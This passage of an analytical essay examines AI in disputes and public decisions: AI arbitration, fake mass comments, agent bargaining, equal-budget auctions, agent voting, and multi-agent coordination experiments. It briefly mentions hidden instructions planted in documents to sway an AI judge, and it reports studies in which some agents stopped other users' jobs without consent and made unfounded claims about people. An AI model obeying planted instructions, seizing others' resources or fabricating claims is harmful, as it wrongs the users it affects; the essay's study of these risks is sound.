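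AI can also prevent settlements by making trials cheaper. If it cut each side's trial costs to $4,000, the two sides would save only $8,000 in total by settling, so a larger disagreement about what the case is worth would be enough to stop a deal. Cheaper representation could therefore lead to more trials even if every chatbot gave accurate advice.

Shah and Levy's data don't show this happening. Settlements rose from about 20 percent of resolved self-represented cases to 23 percent. But those figures cover only people without lawyers whose cases ended within six months. The lawyers' complaints are about clients who second-guess them, so the complaints could still be right.

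A chatbot that works for neither side may help settle a dispute. The Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation* describes a deadlocked dispute between a landlord and a tenant, in which a mediator named Sankary asked ChatGPT for a fair figure. Both sides agreed to accept it, unseen, if their talks failed. They resumed bargaining, settled at $270,000, and then learned that ChatGPT's figure had been $275,000. Neither knew whom the hidden number would favour, so both had a reason to prefer a deal they could control. This is one anecdote, but a mediator could easily repeat the method.

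### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA-ICDR) runs private alternatives to court. On 3 November 2025, it made an AI arbitrator available for two-party construction disputes (AAA-ICDR, 2025). The AI arbitrator takes only cases that can be decided from documents, without hearing witnesses, and both sides must opt in.

The AI analyses the claims and evidence, applies the law and drafts an award. A human arbitrator trained by the association reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues it. The human remains responsible for the decision and its reasoning, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator*. The association expects the process to take at least 20 to 25 percent less time and cost about 35 percent less.

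Those savings are forecasts, and they don't show whether the awards are right. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, called the results uncertain and noted that the association was already asking which kind of documents-only case should come next. It would help to know how often the human arbitrator changes the draft. If that almost never happens, either the AI is very good or the review has become a formality. To find out which, someone would have to decide a sample of cases without seeing the draft.

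### Writing for a machine judge

Lawyers have always tried to guess what will persuade a judge, but if the judge is an AI, they may be able to test their guesses. An advocate could have an AI write 200 versions of a submission, run each through a model similar to the judge, and file the one that gets the largest award. If both sides do this, each will again have to keep doing more to match the other.

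Regular litigants would probably be better at learning what persuades an AI judge. A building company with 50 disputes a year could compare its awards to see which arguments tend to win, but a homeowner with one dispute would have nothing to compare. An advocate might also hide instructions to the AI in a document, a trick that worked on the weaker shopping agents in Microsoft's simulated market. And if AI judges prefer AI-written arguments, as AI assistants preferred AI-written product descriptions, a person who writes her own submission could be at a disadvantage for no good reason.

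A human reviewer can catch some of this, but only by reading the original documents, because a draft award based on a hidden instruction could look sensible on its own. The association could also have a second AI reduce each submission to a plain list of facts and arguments before the first one decides, so that style counts for less. That would help the homeowner, provided the list didn't leave out her best point.

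Construction companies can refuse the AI arbitrator, but patients usually can't choose how their insurer reads an appeal. Software may still serve some patients better, because it can read the whole letter and compare it with the policy, while a hurried human reviewer may barely glance at it. The patient who wants six more sessions of physiotherapy would benefit from this if the insurer also let the software approve the sessions and sent a doctor only the appeals that the software did not approve.

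## Public decisions with one agent per person or one for everyone

Some conflicts involve a whole street or country, unlike the individual complaints that insurers and courts decide. People try to influence the outcome by commenting, bargaining or voting. A personal AI agent could do any of these for its user, or a single AI could collect everyone's views and look for an answer that most people can accept.

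### Comments that nobody wrote

American government agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone and consider them before making it final. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission used this procedure to repeal net neutrality, rules that stopped internet providers from slowing down websites or charging them for faster access. It received more than 22 million comments. Nearly 18 million were fake, according to an investigation by New York's attorney general that Arbel (2021) describes in *New York Attorney General*.

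An industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repeal, or about 50 cents each. The marketing companies it hired copied names and addresses they already had, and one used details from a data breach. On the other side, a 19-year-old Californian submitted 7.7 million fake comments, and another 1.6 million came from a source the investigators could not identify. The two sides had nearly equal numbers of fake comments, which together far outnumbered the roughly four million real ones.

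All this happened five years before ChatGPT. In June 2025, the air pollution regulator for the Los Angeles area voted 7 to 5 against a plan to charge fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the plan, compared with the usual fewer than ten comments on an agenda item. A consultant had hired CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform, to generate the emails, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

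Staff at the regulator contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that only five replied, and that three of them knew nothing about the emails. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of false emails could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign, though the company offers AI tools that personalise messages.

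The emails may not have decided the vote either. The consultant said the platform made the difference, but he has an interest in saying so. By his own count, almost 40 local governments also opposed the plan, and a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge.

### What officials can learn from volume

CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people to get its 20,000 emails. Even if every email was genuine, only about 4 percent of those people responded, and the regulator didn't learn what the other 96 percent thought. A campaign that contacted twice as many people might have produced 40,000 emails without anyone changing their mind. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen residents would measure opinion much better, to within about 3 percentage points.

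As with insurance appeals, the number of letters officials receive is a weaker measure of how much people care when sending one takes a single click. Officials can easily group identical form letters, but AI can word each letter differently, so looking for copies is no longer enough to tell a campaign from thousands of people writing separately.

Officials may not have been counting comments in the first place. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) matched 70,075 comments on 36 proposed environmental rules to the specific requirements they discussed, such as a deadline or a pollution limit. The agency revised 62 percent of the requirements that drew at least one opponent and 68 percent of those that drew at least one supporter, a difference that could easily be chance. Requirements that five or more people discussed changed more often than the rest (69 percent against 52), but the difference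 was no longer statistically clear when requirements were compared only with others in the same rule. Most of the requirements that changed had drawn no comments.

The comments date from 2010 to 2022, so they mostly predate chatbots. An agency that never gave weight to the number of comments has less to fear from fake ones, although the elected officials on a local board may be more easily swayed by numbers. An agency's citation of a comment in the final rule is also weak evidence that the comment had influence. Fan and Yao mention a study by Love, which found that about two thirds of agencies' citations of comments had no matching change in the rule. According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Love thinks agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record they can defend in court.

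The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021) describes a debate over mass comment campaigns. Some participants wanted to discourage them because rulemaking is not a referendum. Others replied that the campaigns reveal public values and help predict whether people will obey a rule. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes a sensible compromise in which agencies count form letters as a sign of public concern but not as independent technical evidence. A thousand letters about asthma can show that a town is worried, but one letter with a new measurement may matter more in deciding where to set a pollution limit.

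Personal agents could help people write that second kind of letter. A proposed rule can run to 200 pages. Fan and Yao argue that people are most unequal in their ability to find and challenge the requirements that affect them. An agent could read the whole rule and tell a bakery owner that a deadline on page 140 would close the bakery for a week.

A Californian law signed in September 2026 tries to allow this kind of help while stopping floods of comments. An AI system does not count as a member of the public under the law, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). People may still use AI to take part if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person", but they may not knowingly use it to pretend that someone else took part. Two civil liberties groups objected that the bill created barriers to participation without doing much about fraud,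 according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law would presumably let 20,000 willing people each send one email written by AI, so officials will still have to decide how much large numbers of emails should count.

### Paying for a quiet night

Comments leave the decision to officials. Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that personal agents could let people settle many of these conflicts themselves. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The essay builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were cheap and easy, people could use private payments, rather than regulation, to settle conflicts over harm one does to another.

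Suppose a café plays music late into the night. The music is worth $30 a night to the owner in extra sales, but it keeps 15 neighbours awake, each of whom would pay $3 a night for quiet, or $45 in total. If the café is entitled to play, any payment from the neighbours between $30 and $45 would end the music and leave everyone better off. At $36, the owner gains $6 and the neighbours share a gain of $9.

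The surplus is only $15 a night, or a dollar per neighbour. If it costs the neighbours more than that to find each other, agree on shares and check that the café keeps its promise, the deal isn't worth making. Krier thinks these transaction costs are the main reason governments rely on blunt rules instead. AI agents could cut them to pennies. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, makes a similar prediction.

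Easy bargaining would also allow more specific rules. Suppose the neighbours mind the music much less on Saturdays, at $1 each. They lose $15 in total and the café gains $30, so the music should go on. Neither a ban on late music nor a general permission would suit both Saturdays and the other nights. In one of Krier's examples, a delivery lorry's agent sees a higher charge for driving past the home of a child with asthma. If a woman in labour needs the road, everyone's agents drop the charge.

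### Why the neighbours might not pay

The neighbours can't buy quiet separately, because if the music stops for one it stops for all. Suppose they divide a $30 payment to the café in proportion to the losses they report. If all are honest, each pays $2 and is $1 better off. If one neighbour's agent reports no loss, that neighbour pays nothing and still gets a quiet night worth $3, while the other 14 pay $2.14 each. The café can still get its $30 if five neighbours do this, but if a sixth does, the remaining nine will pay at most $27 and the music continues.

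Private information can also prevent a deal between one buyer and one seller, but here each neighbour can hope that 14 others will pay. A more loyal agent may make the problem worse, because its user gains by understating the loss.

Economists know a rule that removes the temptation to under-report. Each neighbour pays only the amount by which the others' reported losses fall short of $30, so reporting a lower loss never reduces her own payment. In this case, the others' reported losses always total $42, so no neighbour pays anything and the café's $30 has to come from someone else.

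The problem reverses if the neighbours have a right to quiet. Suppose the café is hosting a wedding and the music is worth $75 to it that night. It can afford to pay 15 neighbours $3 each, but it needs all of them to agree. If 14 accept $3, the last can demand up to $33.

Krier suggests that neighbours in this position form a bargaining club. Each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and the software makes the café a single offer that pays everyone the same amount. He says exaggerating would not raise anyone's payment, but it could if everyone has to consent, because the payment must satisfy the neighbour who entered the highest figure. If she would accept $3 but enters $4, the café pays $60 in total, which is still worthwhile for it, and she gains a dollar.

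His other safeguard is a tax on the price people claim. At 10 percent, a neighbour who always says her quiet is worth $33 pays $3.30 a night, more than the quiet is worth to her. The tax would discourage absurd demands, but it would also charge people who really do value quiet that much.

### Who starts with the right?

In the original example, the legal right affects who ends up richer, but the music stops whoever has it. If the neighbours have the right, the café would have to offer them $45 for a night of music worth $30 to it, so it stays quiet and nobody pays. If the café has the right, the neighbours pay it at least $30 to stop the music.

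In practice, who holds the right may determine both who pays and whether the music plays. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which psychologists call the endowment effect. Suppose each of 15 neighbours would pay only $1.50 for quiet but would want $3 to give it up. If the café has the right, the neighbours can raise only $22.50, which is less than the café would accept, and the music continues. If the neighbours have the right, they won't accept less than $45, which is more than the café would pay, and the music stops. Making bargaining easier can't settle which of these results is correct.

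Krier acknowledges this and would start from the rights in existing law, which democratic politics could change. This is a large concession, because much of the political argument over a café's licence is about who should have those rights. Easy payments could also create new disputes, because if cafés can charge for silence, a quiet café has a reason to buy loudspeakers so that it can be paid not to use them.

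Wealth also affects the outcome. A cleaner who gets up at four may need sleep more than anyone else on the street but be able to spare only 50 cents a night. If all 15 neighbours were in her position, they could raise only $7.50, and the music would continue even though it did more harm than it would on a richer street. Krier suggests that governments provide basic agents to people who can't afford one, as they provide public defenders. A free agent would bargain better for the cleaner, but she would still have only 50 cents a night to offer. Krier also suggests that communities settle some questions by equal votes instead of payments.

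### Auctions with equal budgets

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose giving every user's agent the same amount of a special currency to bid with, which would reduce the influence of wealth. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwreck survivors dividing up an island by bidding for what they want with equal numbers of clamshells. Afterwards, nobody should envy what another person has, because they could have bid for it themselves.

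On the café's street, each resident might get 100 credits a month for local matters. The cleaner's agent could spend 80 of them on quiet weeknights and leave the parking spaces to other people. Her bid would reflect how much sleep matters to her compared with the other things she could bid for, rather than how much money she has.

Somebody would still have to decide who gets credits and what the credits can buy. The café's owner is one person against 15 neighbours, while her customers, who may live elsewhere, have no credits. If people can secretly sell credits for cash, richer people can again buy more influence. Residents might all want quiet on the same night, and one of them could let the others bid for it and save her own credits for a parking space.

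Equal budgets also don't make the agents equally skilled. Every agent in Anthropic's Project Deal had the same $100 to spend, but those built on the stronger model got better prices. The DeepMind proposal therefore needs either agents of similar quality or auction rules simple enough that skill hardly matters.

### One agent each against one for all

Agents may cooperate badly even when they have good reason to cooperate. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single coordinator that served everyone with teams in which each user had their own agent. They used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and usually ran each scenario 20 times.

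In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight on a shared computing budget too small for all of them. In the second, four programmers wanted their fixes in a software release, but there was no time to test them all. In the third, urgent patients phoned a fully booked clinic, which had to move routine appointments to fit them in. In the last, groups of friends or travellers placed a shared food order or booked a trip, and one person had a special request, such as eating early because of medication.

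The table shows results for two Claude models when the team's agents could message each other. In the first two settings, the score is the value of the finished work as a percentage of the best possible result. In the clinic, it is the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| | Opus 5, one for all | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, one for all | Sonnet 5, one each |
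|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the shared orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as the teams did. Without messages, the teams' results in the computing setting fell to 7 percent with Opus and 2 percent with Sonnet. But in the clinic, where agents could also read shared notes, Opus teams did better when they could not message each other.

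### What went wrong in the teams

In the computing setting, many agents never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share that did fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. No agent was responsible for deciding whose jobs mattered most. When Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

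Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and on Qwen were too forceful, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 never did this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so rewarding agents only for the group's total would encourage them to take resources from other users, few of whom would accept it.

The shared orders often failed because of timing. Someone almost always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but the message arrived before that agent paid in only about half to two thirds of cases. When the researchers reran failed Opus orders and blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent met the request, compared with 46 percent when they reran the orders without the block. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, an agent also made an unfounded claim about a person.

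In the clinic, the Opus agents often had all the facts they needed but booked urgent patients on a later day rather than move a routine appointment. Telling the agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call raised the team's score from 71 to 95 percent. The coordinator scored 84 percent without these instructions, which might have helped it too.

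Identical agents can also fail because they all make the same sensible choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine copies of a Claude Haiku model that could each send a job to either of two services, without seeing each other's choices. After learning that the first service was working again, all nine chose it. It completed six jobs, while the second service went unused. With a coordinator sending some jobs to the second service, the two could have completed eight.

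These experiments support having a common procedure more than they support giving everyone the same agent. They make the coordinator's job easier than it would be in real public decisions, because Paliskara and colleagues decided what each job was worth and the users did not exaggerate. If the café's owner and neighbours all reported to one coordinator, each would have a reason to overstate their case, and the coordinator would need a way to check their claims. Language models also helped write all the scenarios, and the researchers did not compare the AI judgments of consent and fabrication with human ones.

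### A mediator that drafts for everyone

A shared AI can also mediate instead of deciding. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in Britain and reported the results in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024).

People in small groups privately wrote their opinions on a political question. One model drafted several statements that might express the group's common ground, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes and showed the group the winning statements. Participants criticised the draft, and the system used their criticisms to write a new version.

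Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

The successful statements included points from people in the minority while respecting the majority's position. This is better than averaging opinions, but it doesn't guarantee that the minority gets anything it wants. On the café's street, everyone might endorse a statement that music matters to the neighbourhood and that people need to sleep. The owner could see her view in it and still lose every late night, and the statement would not settle when the music should stop. The machine also did not check facts, so a group could agree on something false.

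Researchers later tried to train models to reach agreements on their own. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model opposing personalities and had them discuss moral dilemmas. The model received no reward if the copies failed to agree. It became much better at resolving conflicts, but other AI models judged whether the copies had agreed and how good the agreements were. The results therefore don't show that real opponents would accept such agreements.

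### Does a single mediator have too much power?

A mediator that writes the only draft can influence the result even if everyone votes on the draft. It chooses which disagreement to mention first and which compromise to present as natural. A slight bias in the model would push thousands of groups in the same direction, and whoever controlled the model could add one deliberately. Krier's objection to central planners, that they lack local knowledge and attract lobbyists, would also apply to such a mediator.

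The Habermas Machine only writes drafts, and people can reject those they dislike, but they may still miss a better proposal that the machine never made. Organisers could let participants submit their own drafts, or have models from several companies each write one and let the group choose without knowing which model wrote which. They could also publish the drafts and votes so that outsiders could look for a pattern across many groups.

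Giving each person a separate agent wouldn't necessarily spread power more widely. If three companies make nearly all the agents, a bias in one company's agents affects about a third of the participants, and the companies may share some biases. *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study cited by Baronchelli, found that different language models give similar answers. The advantage of personal agents is that a user can correct or replace her own without persuading anyone else, while a group that distrusts its shared mediator has to agree on a new one.

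### Agents that vote

Krier imagines agents that know their users' values well enough to deliberate and vote for them continuously, instead of once every few years. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tested part of this idea in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024). They trained models on Brazilians' opinions about 67 policy proposals from the 2022 presidential election, then used the models to predict choices left out of the training data. The predictions were right 69 to 76 percent of the time.

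Whether that is good enough depends on the size of the vote. Suppose nine of the café's 15 neighbours want to ban late music, six don't, and each agent has a 75 percent chance of voting as its user would. If the errors are independent, the agents would reject the ban about a third of the time. In a city where 60 percent of people want a ban, about 55 percent of the agents would vote for it, so the ban would almost certainly pass.

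In a large vote, the greater danger is that agents misunderstand some groups more than others. The models in the Brazilian study predicted the choices of liberal and college-educated people better than those of others. Suppose 45 percent of a city supports a proposal and 55 percent opposes it. If agents misjudge 15 percent of the supporters and 30 percent of the opponents, they will report almost 55 percent support, and the proposal will pass even though most people oppose it. A recount would not reveal the error, because every agent would have voted once.

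*LLM Voting*, by Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024), compared GPT-4 and Llama 2 with people in an experimental vote. The models' choices depended on the order of the options and were less varied than people's. Describing a particular voter to the model brought its choices closer to human ones. Newer models probably predict better, but a person's views on other subjects may not reveal what they would think about a question they have never considered.

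An agent can also deliberate for someone without voting. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained models to stand in for people in a search for consensus. They judged an agent by whether the group reached an equivalent result when it replaced a person. They found the approach feasible, but this standard is lenient towards errors about any one individual, since one person often doesn't change a group's result. An agent could leave out someone's objection without affecting the result, and that person may still feel unheard.

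An agent could send its user the vote it intends to cast, with a one-sentence explanation, and wait for her approval. Reviewing one vote a month about her street might take her ten seconds. With hundreds of votes a week, she would soon approve everything without reading it, so how often people have to vote matters as much as how well their agents know them.

### Who governs the agents' dealings?

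Somebody has to choose the voting rule, the size of the budgets and the starting rights before any of these systems can work. Baronchelli thinks who makes these choices matters more than whether each agent behaves well. He notes that the DeepMind researchers expect an economy of agents to emerge by accident unless someone designs it, and he is alarmed that nobody seems to be in charge.

Krier would have the law set the outer limits for agents and companies set terms for their own agents. Within those limits, an agent would serve its user. He expects mainly competition to keep agents serving users well, because users will leave agents that don't. Project Deal is a reason to doubt this, since people with the weaker agent rated their deals as fair as everyone else rated theirs. Competition also can't fix a convention that all the agents follow, because switching agents doesn't change it.

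Baronchelli would divide power among different institutions, as markets do, rather than have a single sovereign settle such matters, as Hobbes wanted. In share trading, for example, an exchange matches orders, a regulator can investigate the exchange, and a court can overrule the regulator, so none of them has to be trustworthy in everything.

On the café's street, the council could decide who has the right to make noise, and a company could run the software the agents use to bargain. An independent tester could check whether the software favours cafés that pay the company, and a court could hear a neighbour who says her agent agreed to something she never authorised. If the company did all of this, she would have to complain to the company that wrote the rule and profited from it.

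When authority is divided, the council may send her to the company, and the company may send her to the court, which could take a year to decide a dispute worth $3 a night. She would need one place to complain that must pass her case to whoever can change the result. Her own agent could then follow up.
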